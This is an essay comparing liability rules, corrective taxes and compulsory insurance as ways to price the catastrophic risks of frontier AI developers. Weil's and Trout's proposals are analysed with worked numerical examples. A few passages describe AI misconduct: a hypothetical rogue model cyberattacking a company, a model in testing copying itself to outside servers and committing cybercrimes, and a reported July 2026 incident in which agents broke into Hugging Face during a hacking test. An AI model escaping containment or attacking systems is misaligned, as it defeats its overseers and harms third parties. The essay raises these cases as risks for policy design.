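# Mandatory liability insurance as a way to price the risks of frontier AI

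## How a liability premium prices risk, and why very large losses escape it

Mandatory liability insurance is a legal duty to hold a policy that pays the damages the policyholder owes to others. Most US states require it of car owners, and operators of nuclear plants must likewise show that they can pay for the harm an accident would do. Several legal scholars now want to extend the duty to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. An insurer would lose money if it charged a dangerous developer too low a premium, so supporters expect premiums to put a price on each developer's risk without a regulator having to estimate the damage.

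Supporters of mandatory insurance concede that no insurer could pay for a catastrophe costing trillions of dollars. For dangers of that size, some would add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss. Others would set up industry pools or a state insurer to cover losses above the private limit. Sceptics prefer public safety rules or licensed auditors. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out much of the economics behind the argument from the 1980s onwards, with cars, chemical plants and nuclear power stations in mind.

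### Harm to strangers

Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. If an AI company's software corrupts a customer's accounts, the customer can demand a discount or go to a competitor, either of which costs the company money. Shavell (2005) argues in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that forcing a firm to hold insurance tends to do more harm than good when its possible victims are its own customers, because they already take the risk they know of into account when they buy. People outside the transaction can't put this pressure on the company. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that much of the risk from frontier AI falls on such people, and gives the example of a rogue model that launches a cyberattack on a company that is neither its developer nor its user.

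Suppose a developer can spend x each year on precautions. The yearly probability of an accident is p(x), which falls by less and less as x rises, and an accident would cost strangers L. The expected total cost per year is x + p(x)·L. It is lowest at the level of care x* where one more dollar of precaution cuts the expected harm by one dollar, so −p′(x*)·L = 1. A developer that does not have to pay for the harm considers only x, so it spends only what its customers and its own potential losses justify.

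*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) uses this model to compare the two main liability rules. Under strict liability, injurers pay for any harm they cause, regardless of care. Under negligence, they pay only if their care fell short of a standard set by the court. Both rules can produce the right amount of care. A strictly liable developer has an expected cost of x + p(x)·L, which is the whole social cost, so it chooses x*. Under negligence with the standard set at x*, a developer that complies spends x* and owes nothing. One that falls short has an expected cost of x + p(x)·L, which is never less than x* + p(x*)·L and so exceeds x*, making it cheaper to comply.

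Under strict liability, a court only has to measure the harm. Under negligence, it must also determine how much care was appropriate and how much the defendant took, and it leaves out of the standard any precaution it cannot observe. This could benefit an AI developer, since few judges can tell how much testing a new model should have had. Negligence also results in too much of the activity. A careful developer pays x* per model for care but not for the accidents that still happen, so it ignores their expected cost, p(x*)·L, when deciding how many models to release. Courts nonetheless use negligence for most accidents and keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

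It is unsettled how liability law applies to frontier AI. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) lists four parts of US law that could apply: negligence, products liability for defective goods, strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, and the rule that makes employers liable for their employees' actions, which courts might extend to AI agents. It adds that a terrorist who misuses a model will not have enough money to be worth suing, which raises the question of whether the model's developer should pay instead. The model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, on the ground that the law has always treated such risks as abnormally dangerous.

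The choice of liability rule matters because a liability policy pays only what the policyholder owes. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warned California's advisers on AI policy that a duty to insure achieves little if gaps in the law or statutory immunities mean that developers never owe anything, because premiums would then stop tracking the risk. Relying on negligence alone creates such a gap. In Shavell's model, a developer that takes due care owes nothing, so its premium is zero even if its product remains dangerous. Courts make mistakes about care, so careful firms would still pay something, but their premiums would reflect their chance of losing a lawsuit more than the danger they create. Premiums can reflect all the harm a developer does only under strict liability.

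### A tax or a premium

A government could also tax the risk instead of relying on the courts. A corrective tax, which economists have recommended for pollution since A. C. Pigou, charges each firm the harm it can expect to cause, so the government must know that figure. *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell 2010) assumes that the state can see how much of an activity each firm carries on but not how dangerous each firm's version of it is, and shows that the best available tax is then the average expected harm. If two developers release the same number of models, one with an expected harm of $5m per model and the other with $15m, both pay $10m per model. The safer one then releases too few models and the more dangerous one too many, and neither can lower its tax by becoming safer. Under liability, the state only has to measure harm that has already happened, and each firm estimates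 its own expected liability.

Liability also misses some harm, because some injurers escape suit. Victims may be unable to trace the harm to whoever caused it, or each victim's harm may be too small to be worth a lawsuit. Shavell concludes that the law should use liability to the full and add a tax only for the harm that lawsuits miss. He expects the tax to do better mainly against pollution of the air and of large bodies of water, where a ton of pollutant does much the same damage whoever emits it and its source is hard to prove. Weil and Arnold expect that victims of AI harms, by contrast, will generally be able to trace them to a particular system, but they think nobody can measure AI risk in advance. They therefore reject an AI risk tax as impractical and give liability the role that a carbon price plays in climate policy.

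Their objection to the tax applies to a premium as well, because an insurer also has to put a number on the risk before anything has gone wrong. But the insurer bears the cost of its own mistakes. Weil argues that it loses money on claims if it charges too little and loses the client if it charges too much. He adds that it does not need to know the true probability of a catastrophe, only a price at which it is willing to provide cover, set high where the evidence is thin. A tax authority loses no money if it guesses wrong, and a legislature would first have to agree on the guess.

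The tax still has one advantage that matters a lot for AI, though Shavell mentions it only in a footnote. A firm can often afford a tax equal to its expected harm even when it could never pay for the harm itself. A 2% yearly chance of a $100bn loss would carry a tax of $2bn a year, which a firm with $10bn could pay for some time. The same firm could pay only a tenth of a $100bn judgment.

### The parts of a premium

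To set a premium, an insurer first estimates the probabilities and sizes of the losses a client might cause. The client pays each loss up to the deductible, and the insurer pays the rest up to the policy limit. With a loss of L, a deductible of D and a limit of M, the insurer pays L − D, but never less than zero or more than M. It multiplies each possible payment by its probability and adds up the results to get its expected claims. It then adds a loading to cover its running costs, a return on the capital it has to hold, and the uncertainty of its estimates. Weil expects insurers to charge extra when a developer's risk is hard to judge, and he welcomes this because it gives developers a reason to make their systems easier to evaluate.

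The following figures are invented. They describe a developer whose policy has a deductible of $100m and a limit of $2bn.

| Size of loss | Yearly probability | Expected harm per year | Insurer pays if it happens | Expected claims per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50m | 10% | $5m | nothing | nothing |
| $1bn | 1% | $10m | $900m | $9m |
| $100bn | 0.1% | $100m | $2bn | $2m |
| All | | $115m | | $11m |

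With a loading of $4m, the premium is $15m a year for a developer that causes $115m a year in expected harm. The $100bn accident accounts for nearly nine-tenths of that harm but less than a fifth of the expected claims. Eliminating the risk of that accident would reduce expected harm to society by $100m a year, but would lower the developer's premium by only about $2m.

The deductible leaves the first part of each loss with the client, because a client that can pass every loss to its insurer has less reason to prevent one. Economists call this problem moral hazard. Insurers also limit it by monitoring their clients and pricing accordingly, and much of what follows depends on whether they can do this.

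### The judgment-proof problem

A defendant's limited wealth caps what it can be made to pay, just as a policy limit caps what an insurer pays, since no court can collect more than the defendant owns. Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay judgment-proof. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, uses the term for anyone who could not pay everything he might owe. His simplest example is a person with $30,000 who treats an accident that costs $100,000 the same as one that costs $30,000. In a larger example, an electric utility with $100m in assets builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because the most it can lose is $100m.

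For a firm that cares only about its average result, the model takes a compact form, which Shavell wrote down in his 2005 article on compulsory insurance. A firm with assets A that could cause harm L chooses x to minimise

x + p(x)·min(A, L),

where min(A, L) is the smaller of the two amounts. The best outcome for society still requires the lowest value of x + p(x)·L. When A is less than L, the firm stops adding precautions at the point where −p′(x)·A = 1, and because A is the smaller number, it stops too early. How much too early depends on the shape of p. If doubling the spending always halves the probability, then a firm whose assets are a tenth of the possible harm spends about a third of what it should and has accidents about three times as often.

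If a developer with $10bn in assets could cause an accident that does $100bn of harm, a precaution costing $300m a year might cut the yearly probability of that accident from 2% to 1%. This would lower society's expected harm from $2bn to $1bn a year, a benefit well above the cost. But the developer can lose only its $10bn, so its own expected loss falls by just $100m a year, from $200m to $100m, and it declines the precaution. The developer will also take on too much risky business. A project that earns it $500m a year looks attractive against an expected loss of $200m, although the project does $2bn of expected harm to other people.

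Shavell found that when a firm's assets cannot cover the harm it might cause, negligence preserves more of its incentive to take care than strict liability does. Under negligence, a firm that takes due care escapes liability altogether, whereas under strict liability care only makes liability less likely. With the figures above, a strictly liable developer would buy the precaution only if it had more than $30bn to lose, because the precaution costs $300m and cuts the probability of losing everything by one percentage point. Under negligence, if the court treated the precaution as due care, buying it would remove a 2% chance of losing everything, so the developer would buy it once it had more than $15bn. A developer with $10bn would decline under either rule.

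MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, disputes the ranking. It holds if care costs the injurer only effort, as Shavell had assumed, but if care costs money, strict liability leads to more care. Shavell's 2005 article explains that a firm that would lose everything in an accident pays for precautions partly with money that would otherwise have gone to its victims, so care costs the firm less. AI developers do spend money on safety, for staff and computing power. In this example, though, the discount is worth only about $3m a year (1% of $300m) and does not change the decision.

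### What compulsory cover adds, and the condition attached to it

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four factors for choosing between liability and direct regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay, how likely they are to escape suit, and what each system costs to run. Frontier AI developers know their systems better than any agency does, which favors liability, but they could do more harm than they can pay for, which favors regulation. Compulsory insurance leaves private parties to judge the risk and makes more private money available to pay for harm.

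The insurance has to be compulsory because a judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy it. If the man with $30,000 bought full cover for a $100,000 liability, 70% of his premium would cover losses he would never have had to bear. In Shavell's model, injurers who are indifferent to risk buy no cover, and those who dislike risk buy it only when their assets exceed a threshold. The developer in the example would pay $800m a year for $40bn of cover (2% of $40bn, excluding the loading) and gain nothing, because a $100bn accident would bankrupt it with or without the policy.

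Now suppose the law requires the $40bn of cover, and the insurer can see whether the developer has taken the precaution and sets the premium accordingly. The precaution lowers the premium from $800m to $400m. The developer also saves the same $100m as before on its own assets, which an accident would still consume. The precaution therefore saves the developer $500m and costs $300m, so the developer takes it. It would not take it if the insurer charged everyone the same premium, or if the required cover were small.

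| Developer's position | Saved on premium | Saved on own expected loss | Total per year | Takes the $300m precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | nothing | $100m | $100m | No |
| $40bn of cover, premium follows observed risk | $400m | $100m | $500m | Yes |
| $40bn of cover, flat premium | nothing | $100m | $100m | No |
| $2bn of cover, premium follows observed risk | $20m | $100m | $120m | No |

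In this example the precaution is worth its cost to the firm once its assets and cover together exceed $30bn, so a little over $20bn of cover would be enough. More generally, Shavell's 2005 article shows that if a firm must hold assets and cover that add up to z, and the insurer can observe its care, the firm behaves as though it had z to lose and minimises x + p(x)·z.

Shavell identifies two ways in which a flat premium can be worse than no insurance. The first is ordinary moral hazard. Suppose a smaller accident would cost $5bn, which the developer could pay itself. Without insurance, a precaution that cuts its probability from 2% to 1% is worth $50m a year to the developer. With $40bn of flat-rate cover and no deductible, the precaution is worth nothing to the developer, because the insurer would pay the whole $5bn. The second is that paying the premium leaves the developer with less to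 lose. After paying $800m for its policy, it has $9.2bn left instead of $10bn, so the precaution against the $100bn accident is worth $92m to it instead of $100m. In Shavell's 1986 model, a firm takes no care at all if it must insure in full and its insurer cannot observe its care. He suggests in the same paper that the electric utility, now with $200m of its own and a compulsory $1bn policy, might give up frequent inspections or better staff training if neither would change its premium.

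He thought that insurers would find it easy to check for a safety device and hard to check how people behave. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists ways insurers can respond to this problem. They can leave part of the loss with the client, price each client separately, monitor clients, refuse cover or attach conditions to it, and decline to pay when a client has broken those conditions. Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, says there is a net regulatory effect when these efforts reduce harm more than the cover encourages it. He grants that insurers in other industries have sometimes achieved this and sometimes failed.

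A government that doubted its insurers could instead require every developer to hold a minimum amount of assets. Shavell objected in 1986 that such a rule shuts out firms that could easily pay for the harm they are likely to do. He describes a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars but whose expected losses are about $100,000. A $2m asset requirement would exclude an owner who would gladly have paid the $100,000. In a formal comparison in 2005, he found that compulsory insurance is better wherever insurers can observe how much care firms take, since it makes poorer firms behave as though they were richer. Where insurers cannot observe this, either policy may be better, because a minimum-asset rule, unlike insurance, does not weaken the care taken by the firms it lets in.

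In one of his examples, an injurer with assets of 50 can spend 2.49 on care that cuts the probability of a harm of 100 from 15% to 10%. Care saves it 2.50, slightly more than it costs, so it takes care. If the law then makes it buy enough insurance to bring its assets and cover together to about 87, the premium leaves it with less than 46.34. Care now saves it less than 2.32, so it stops taking care.

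The article is mainly about individuals. For them, the best coverage requirement may be lower than the full harm, because some people with a good reason to drive cannot afford the premium. A company can borrow against its future profits, so for companies that endanger strangers Shavell favours compulsory cover for the full harm, again provided that insurers can observe care. In the example, this would mean $90bn of cover on top of the developer's $10bn.

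### Losses above the limit

If the policy stops at $40bn, the victims of the $100bn accident can collect at most $50bn, so the developer weighs its precautions as if the accident cost half of what it does. If the precaution cost $700m a year, it would still leave society $300m a year better off, but the developer would refuse it because its own gain would be only $500m.

Mandatory insurance gives a developer less incentive to make an accident smaller than to make it less likely. Kim and Koh's *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* reworks Shavell's 2005 model for injurers who can influence the size of the harm but not its probability, and finds that the best policy may be to ban judgment-proof parties from the activity. The example suggests why. Suppose that better containment would halve the damage from $100bn to $50bn and leave the probability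 at 2%. Expected harm would fall by $1bn a year, but the developer would save nothing, with or without its $40bn policy, because even the smaller accident would exhaust its assets and its cover.

Raising the limit helps only as far as the insurer can pay. An insurer whose promises exceed its capital is judgment-proof in the same way as its client, and Weil accepts that for extreme and improbable catastrophes an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He therefore aims the requirement at what he calls the insurable layer, the losses that private capital can pay. Real frontier developers are worth more on paper than the $10bn in the example, but he argues that the largest harms their systems might cause would still far exceed what the companies would fetch in liquidation.

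The uninsurable tail consists of losses too large for any insurer or defendant to pay. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion and says that an AI-enabled catastrophe could cost as much or more. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a $16 trillion loss amounts to $16bn a year in expected harm, but it would add only $40m to the yearly premium on a policy capped at $40bn. The risk of human extinction would add nothing, since no one would be left to sue or hear the case.

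## The case for requiring developers to buy private insurance

Supporters of compulsory insurance base their case on the losses that a policy can pay. Weil argues that insurers should judge how dangerous each frontier developer is, because they lose their own money if they judge badly. Cristian Trout also favours a mandate, but he thinks developers' inability to pay for losses distorts their choices less than the race between them and their neglect of rare disasters. He also thinks a badly drafted mandate would achieve almost nothing.

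### The insurer as verifier

Weil responds to people who want developers to hire safety auditors licensed by the state. An auditor who needs the developer's repeat business has a reason to be lenient. An insurer also depends on payments from the company it assesses, but it has to pay for the accidents it wrongly thought unlikely.

Under his scheme, the law would set a minimum amount of cover, which could vary with circumstances, and each developer would have to find an insurer willing to sell it. The insurer would look at what it can observe before any loss: how much computing power went into a model, how the model did in tests of its capabilities and safety, and how widely the developer deploys it. It could employ the same specialists as an auditor, or pay an independent firm that would then answer to a client with money at stake. It could also write safety rules into the contract. Because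 its capital would be at risk for as long as the policy ran, the insurer would keep monitoring the developer and could make further cover conditional on fixing any problems. The developer would find that condition hard to ignore because the law would require it to be insured.

The state would license the insurers, set the minimum coverage and check that insurers stay solvent and treat clients properly. Weil says none of this requires officials to judge which AI models are safe. Insured developers would remain legally liable for the harm they cause.

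Critics object that insurers cannot write multi-year policies on a technology that changes within months. Weil answers that businesses buy liability cover one year at a time, and that the policy covers the whole firm, whatever products it has that year. He compares this to workers' compensation, which pays for injuries at work. The insurer charges according to the payroll an employer expects, then corrects the bill at the end of the year. A developer's premium would likewise change with its activities. The insurer would reassess the developer if there was a new frontier training run, capabilities beyond those it had evaluated, or an open-weights release. In an open-weights release, a developer that previously offered a model only through its own servers publishes the numbers that make up the model, so that anyone can run it. The existing policy would cover routine updates.

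Yearly policies work less well when the harm appears late. Trout gives the example of asbestos. Mid-twentieth-century insurers sold policies that covered incidents in the policy year, no matter when the victims sued. Workers breathed the dust in the 1950s and 1960s, and the lawsuits arrived decades later, when insurers could no longer raise the price of those policies. Open weights raise a related difficulty because a developer cannot recall them. An insurer could charge the developer more in the year of release, but if the developer closed two years later, nobody would be paying premiums while other people kept using the model.

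### Fire underwriters and car insurers

Much of Weil's confidence comes from history. In 1894 fire insurers backed a laboratory called the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, because electricity was new and they paid when buildings burned. It became Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark now appears on billions of products. Manufacturers pay for its tests today, and supporters of licensed auditors cite it as proof that testers can stay honest when paid by the companies whose products they test. Weil replies that the laboratory earned its reputation while it answered to insurers. He thinks being paid by manufacturers does little harm now because the people who buy a product are mostly the people it could hurt, and they want it tested properly.

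Cars are a closer comparison to AI, because drivers injure strangers. Insurers pay those strangers' claims, and they fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians. Pedestrians have no say in which cars drivers buy, so carmakers would otherwise have little reason to spend money protecting them. Weil also points to steam boilers, for which insurers set up inspections, and to aviation, where insurers have long made cover depend on the aircraft's condition and the pilot's qualifications.

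Fires and car crashes happen every day, though, and an insurer that misjudges them soon finds out. An insurer of frontier developers could charge too little for a rare disaster and still make a profit every year until the disaster happened. Competition could even encourage this. Trout notes that insurers entering a new market sometimes underprice to win clients and gather data on losses. Weil says that insurers do the job well when, besides bearing the risk, they have enough capital to keep their promises, cover is compulsory, and the client keeps part of each loss.

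He also limits the claim to the insurable layer, because he thinks the premium is a reliable signal only where the insurer's own capital is at stake. He would make insurers disclose their risk assessments and answer in court for false ones, and keep public oversight for the dangers the premium leaves out. These additions weaken his point that the state can manage without expertise in AI. Someone would have to show that an assessment of an extremely rare catastrophe was false, and the officials overseeing the remaining dangers would have to understand them.

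### When insurance reduces harm

Trout asks when insurance makes people safer than liability alone would. He starts with an uninsured firm and looks for what he calls distortions, influences such as a shortage of assets or pressure from competitors that already push the firm away from the best level of care.

Suppose that, on an invented scale, the best level of care is 100 and distortions have pushed a firm down to 60. Once the firm is insured, moral hazard lowers its care to 50, but the insurer's efforts then raise it to 80, so the public gains. If the firm had started at 100, the insurer could at best have restored the care that its own policy had reduced. A case for compulsory insurance therefore has to show that developers take too little care now and that their insurers would not have the same reasons to neglect it.

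For accidents that hurt a developer's own customers, Trout finds little sign of either. Chatbots present invented claims as fact, and a company that fixed the problem would win a lot of business, so competition already drives developers to fund the research. Startups and established insurers have also begun to sell cover against such failures, which makes a mandate harder to justify. He sees far more scope for a mandate covering rare accidents that cost third parties more than $100m. In one of his examples, a model still in testing copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Weil blames the break-in on weakened safeguards and failed containment.

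Trout expected the judgment-proof problem to dominate among developers and found that it did not. He estimated that no company could buy more than $20bn of cover, and asked which developers a judgment of that size would bankrupt. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could pay it, several startups could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to if their investors stood by them. His figures date from mid-2025, and both companies have grown a great deal since. He also doubts that having more money at stake would change developers' conduct much. He asks whether Sam Altman and Elon Musk would behave very differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20bn, or even $80bn, in cash against an accident, and expects readers to say no. This is only an appeal to intuition, but it separates him from Weil, who wants compulsory cover largely because liability beyond what a developer is worth does not deter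 it.

The race for market share matters more in Trout's account. Developers spend on safety where it makes the product better, but research on rare disasters brings in no customers. Unprofitable startups also have more to fear from falling behind than from a possible lawsuit. He cites press reports that leading companies rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them after release, OpenAI's decision to disband the team that worked on controlling superhuman AI, and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. An insurer does not have to choose between safety research and a faster product launch, so he expects it to require a minimum level of safety work that developers would otherwise cut to keep up with competitors.

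Each developer also does less safety research than developers would collectively want, because competitors can copy the results and the one that pays gets only part of the benefit. A single insurer covering every frontier developer would gain from fewer claims across all its clients, so it would have more reason to fund this research. Trout expects it to fund research on controlling untrustworthy agents and on tests for dangerous capabilities. He does not expect it to fund entirely new ways of building AI that have no bearing on its clients' products.

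Trout (2026) argues in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that one AI company's accident could turn the public against the whole industry, as Three Mile Island did for American nuclear power after 1979. Every developer would therefore benefit if the others were careful, but each would rather not pay for its own precautions. Good intentions do not remove the danger, because if ten well-meaning companies each decide separately whether a powerful model is safe to release, the chance that at least one gets it wrong is higher than if one company decides.

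Trout also argues that insurers are likely to judge risk more cautiously than AI developers. Startup founders tend to be optimistic and tolerant of risk, and the company most willing to race ahead is probably the one that most underestimates the danger, just as the winner of an auction has often overestimated what the prize is worth. Insurers see many risks over many years and charge more when they are unsure. Developers may also take more risk if they expect the government to bail them out, but Trout does not find that insurance clearly changes this.

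He says he relies mainly on economic theory, and he does not measure any of these distortions. The evidence that developers neglect rare disasters is suggestive, but it does not show how much more care they should take. It also does not show that an insurer would supply the missing care, which he thinks depends on how the mandate is drafted.

### Two ways to write the mandate

The article compares a mandate that Trout thinks would waste the opportunity with one that he thinks would use it.

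| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers, and businesses that deploy their models | A few developers at the frontier |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, including small and frequent ones | Specific catastrophes |
| Policy limit | About $100m | $2bn or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may add many | None for failures of critical infrastructure, or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm |
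| Who may provide the cover | Almost any insurer, including one the developer owns | Highly rated insurers only, and no pure captives |
| Likely result | Competing insurers wait for losses to teach them the price | One specialised insurer studies the risk in advance |

A captive is an insurance company owned by the firm it insures, and a pure captive insures nobody else. Google and Microsoft already have captives. Under a permissive law, Trout expects the largest developers to insure themselves through pure captives, so no outsider would examine their safety and no premium would leave the corporate group. Smaller developers would pay very high prices on the open market or go without insurance. The broad mandate would also spread insurers' attention over thousands of clients with small policies, and people in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100m get much closer scrutiny.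 If the law let insurers exclude catastrophes, they almost certainly would.

The narrow mandate has the opposite problem, in that nobody may want to sell the cover. Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover at a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the policy limit, and he expects the market to fail much above $500m. The government would then have to help create an insurer. He prefers a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, which would return any surplus to the developers and could borrow their engineers. If developers would not form one, the government could threaten to compel insurers to cover the risk together through a joint underwriting association. Trout expects such an association to charge higher premiums and do less safety work than a mutual, but still to do much more safety work than captives. Nuclear power in the United States has both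 kinds of insurer.

Developers that set safety conditions together might worry about competition law. Trout says a federal statute, the McCarran-Ferguson Act, already shields insurers from much of it, although a mutual could not arbitrarily refuse to admit a rival. He also thinks a mutual would be independent enough to discipline its members, because no single developer would control its board. This is less certain when the mutual has only a handful of members, all of which gain from weak conditions.

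The $2bn limit looks small given the previous section's example, in which a developer with that much cover still refused a precaution against a $100bn accident. An ordinary insurer would have little reason to insist on the precaution either, since it would save only $20m a year in expected claims. Trout's mandate therefore has to work mainly through inspections, conditions of cover and shared research, and through the fear among members of a mutual that one accident would ruin all their reputations. If developers believed such an accident would cost each of them tens of billions of dollars in lost business, they would have reason to force the precaution on a careless member. Otherwise, a mutual would be no stricter than its policy limit justified. A much higher limit would restore the direct incentive, but the capital would be even harder to find.

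According to Trout, insurers that cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one could still charge by company size, scale of deployment and economic sector, as cyber insurers often do. Premiums would then rise with the amount of risky activity but, as with the tax in Shavell's model, a developer that became safer would pay no less. Insurers can restore some of the incentive to become safer by refusing cover to clients that omit a particular safeguard. Trout gives the example of defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text that a model reads.

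Trout has a professional interest in the subject because his employer helps insurers price AI risk and provides AI cover. He states that he finished the research before he joined and that the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative funded it, not the company. His conclusions only partly suit his employer. He finds little reason to require the cover that startups like his now sell for everyday AI failures, and he would have a mutual or an industry pool provide the compulsory cover. But the wider argument that insurers make good private regulators plainly suits a company in that trade.

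### A ceiling on what developers owe

Weil and Trout disagree most sharply about how much a developer should owe. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout proposes a special regime for what he calls Critical AI Occurrences, events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Liability would be strict, capped, and exclusive to the developer, so nobody else would owe damages. He takes this combination from American nuclear law. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability at the most insurance the nuclear industry can obtain.

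Trout gives several reasons for the ceiling. A firm's ability to pay already limits what victims can collect, so a ceiling well above that amount takes nothing from them, and compulsory insurance lets them collect more. Premiums would be prohibitive if insurers faced unlimited losses. Trout also expects developers to run out of useful precautions eventually. He suggests that a ceiling much above $200bn would make them do less business without making them more careful, and that society would lose benefits of AI that developers cannot charge for.

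Some of this fits badly with Trout's later work. A ceiling of $200bn is not well above what Google or Microsoft could pay, since in 2025 he put their net assets at hundreds of billions of dollars and their market values at trillions. Suppose a company worth $600bn could cause a $500bn accident, and a precaution would cut its yearly probability from 2% to 1%. The precaution would be worth $5bn a year to the company without a ceiling but only $2bn with one of $200bn, so the company would refuse to spend $3bn a year on it. Trout can answer that a precaution on that scale is unlikely to exist. Even then, the ceiling would remove part of the advantage of strict liability, which makes a careful company count the harm it still does when it decides how many models to release. He accepts that loss because he thinks AI brings large benefits to people who do not pay for it.

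The argument about premiums also depends on how much cover the law requires. An insurer with a $2bn policy limit pays at most $2bn, even if the developer owes more. Under the narrow mandate of 2025, a $200bn ceiling on liability would therefore do little to lower the price of insurance. It would mainly protect developers and their investors, unless the legislature required cover for the full $200bn.

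Exclusive liability has a stronger link to insurance. If victims could sue the developer, the cloud company and the business that deployed the model, one accident might reach the same insurer through three policies, and the insurer would have to hold capital against all of them. If victims can sue only the developer, the insurer can offer it more cover. But the deploying business then has less reason to be careful, for instance when it decides how much access to give an AI agent. Trout replies that developers can usually prevent harm more cheaply, and that users can do less to prevent it as systems become more autonomous.

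Weil does not discuss a ceiling or exclusive liability in his essay, but his arguments count against both. He presents the absence of legal immunity as an advantage of insurance, and he criticises legal shields for auditor-approved developers because they replace a general incentive to reduce risk with an incentive to do whatever earns the shield. He also wants courts to award punitive damages after near misses, and a ceiling that applied to those awards would restrict them. Trout's 2025 article assumes no particular liability rule, although he still refers to his earlier proposal and says that a high enough ceiling would do little harm. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout proposes that the government provide compulsory insurance for losses that private insurers cannot cover and charge each developer a fee based on its risk.

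### What the state must still decide

With insurance, the state would not have to estimate the harm each developer can expect to cause or certify that a particular model is safe, both of which are difficult. A legislature that wanted to require insurance would still face the following choices.

| Choice | What Weil and Trout propose | What the state would need to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Which companies must insure | Weil: frontier developers. Trout: only a few at the very frontier | Who could cause a catastrophe |
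| Which events the policy covers | Weil: the harms private capital can pay for. Trout: events defined by size of loss, technical failure, type of threat or target | Which disasters are possible |
| Minimum cover | Weil: an amount that varies with circumstances. Trout: $2bn or more | How large losses could be and how much insurers can supply |
| The developer's share of a loss | Trout: leaves the amount open. Weil: cover starts when the developer's assets run out, by Trout's account | How far cover would weaken care |
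| Who may insure | Weil: insurers that pass solvency and conduct checks. Trout: highly rated insurers, no pure captives | Whether an insurer could pay a very large claim |
| A ceiling on liability | Weil: no immunity. Trout: a ceiling well above what developers can pay | How much developers can pay and when more liability stops improving care |

The most important choice is the minimum cover, because it determines how much of a large loss the insurer will take into account when it sets the premium. A legislature that picks the number is therefore making its own estimate of how bad an accident could be, but it needs only one figure, or a few, where a tax would need one for each developer. The minimum could still be so low that a careless developer would hardly notice the premium, or so high that no insurer would sell the policy.

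Weil treats an unaffordable premium as a success, because a developer that it forces to slow down or change direction is probably doing something that is not worth its risk to society. His argument holds if the price reflects the danger. Trout worries that insurers might refuse cover at any price because they lack capital or dislike the novelty, and he says that stopping AI development for that reason would be a pyrrhic victory. The law would have to distinguish developers priced out by the danger of their work from those refused for these other reasons, and would need a rule for developers that cannot get cover.

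Trout's remedy brings back part of the risk estimate that insurance was supposed to replace. A joint underwriting association would have a monopoly, so developers required to buy from it could not look for a better price. He suggested in 2024 that the state could regulate a monopoly insurer's premiums or encourage a mutual instead. A regulator needs some estimate of expected claims to judge whether a premium is excessive, so it would again have to judge how dangerous developers are. A mutual avoids this only if its members can agree on how much each should pay.

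*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) expects disputes over what counts as a covered AI incident, and over how much liability and cover to attach to incidents of different severity. If a hacker uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the insurer will want to know whether this was an AI incident or an ordinary cyberattack. The legislature would also have to choose between cover for incidents that happen in the policy year and cover for claims made in it. That choice decides who pays when harm from a stolen or published model appears after the developer has changed insurers or closed.

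The liability rule also affects how insurers behave. Trout warns that insurers can reduce claims by helping clients avoid blame, and reports that some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who kept outside investigators' findings from the client to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Under negligence, a monopoly insurer could also gain by keeping industry standards low, because courts tend to judge a defendant by common practice. Strict liability would leave less to dispute and make prevention a better investment. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that strict liability can hurt the people it is meant to protect if it raises their cost of insuring against injury by more than the extra safety is worth. This objection probably applies most to customers, who may pay for the developer's cover through higher prices, and less to people who don't buy anything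 from the developer.

One political worry is that insurers that must pay for AI accidents might lobby to reduce developers' liability. Trout replies that lawyers for injured people lobby on the other side, that courts tend to award more when a defendant has insurance, and that a study found insurers had little influence on American tort reforms in the 1970s and 1980s. The other worry is that a working private system would leave governments without experts of their own. Trout takes this seriously, but he notes that the threat of public regulation has helped keep the nuclear industry's private inspectors strict, so governments would need to remain able to carry out that threat.

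Compulsory insurance for frontier developers was still only a proposal when Weil published his essay at the end of July 2026. The AI laws and bills he discusses rely on approved auditors. Connecticut created a pilot scheme for them in the spring of 2026, and the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, would make the largest developers hire them. Weil says an amendment to the federal bill could add an insurance requirement. State and federal lawmakers were moving quickly on AI in 2026, so the law could have changed by December.

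## The case for punitive damages on risks no insurer can cover

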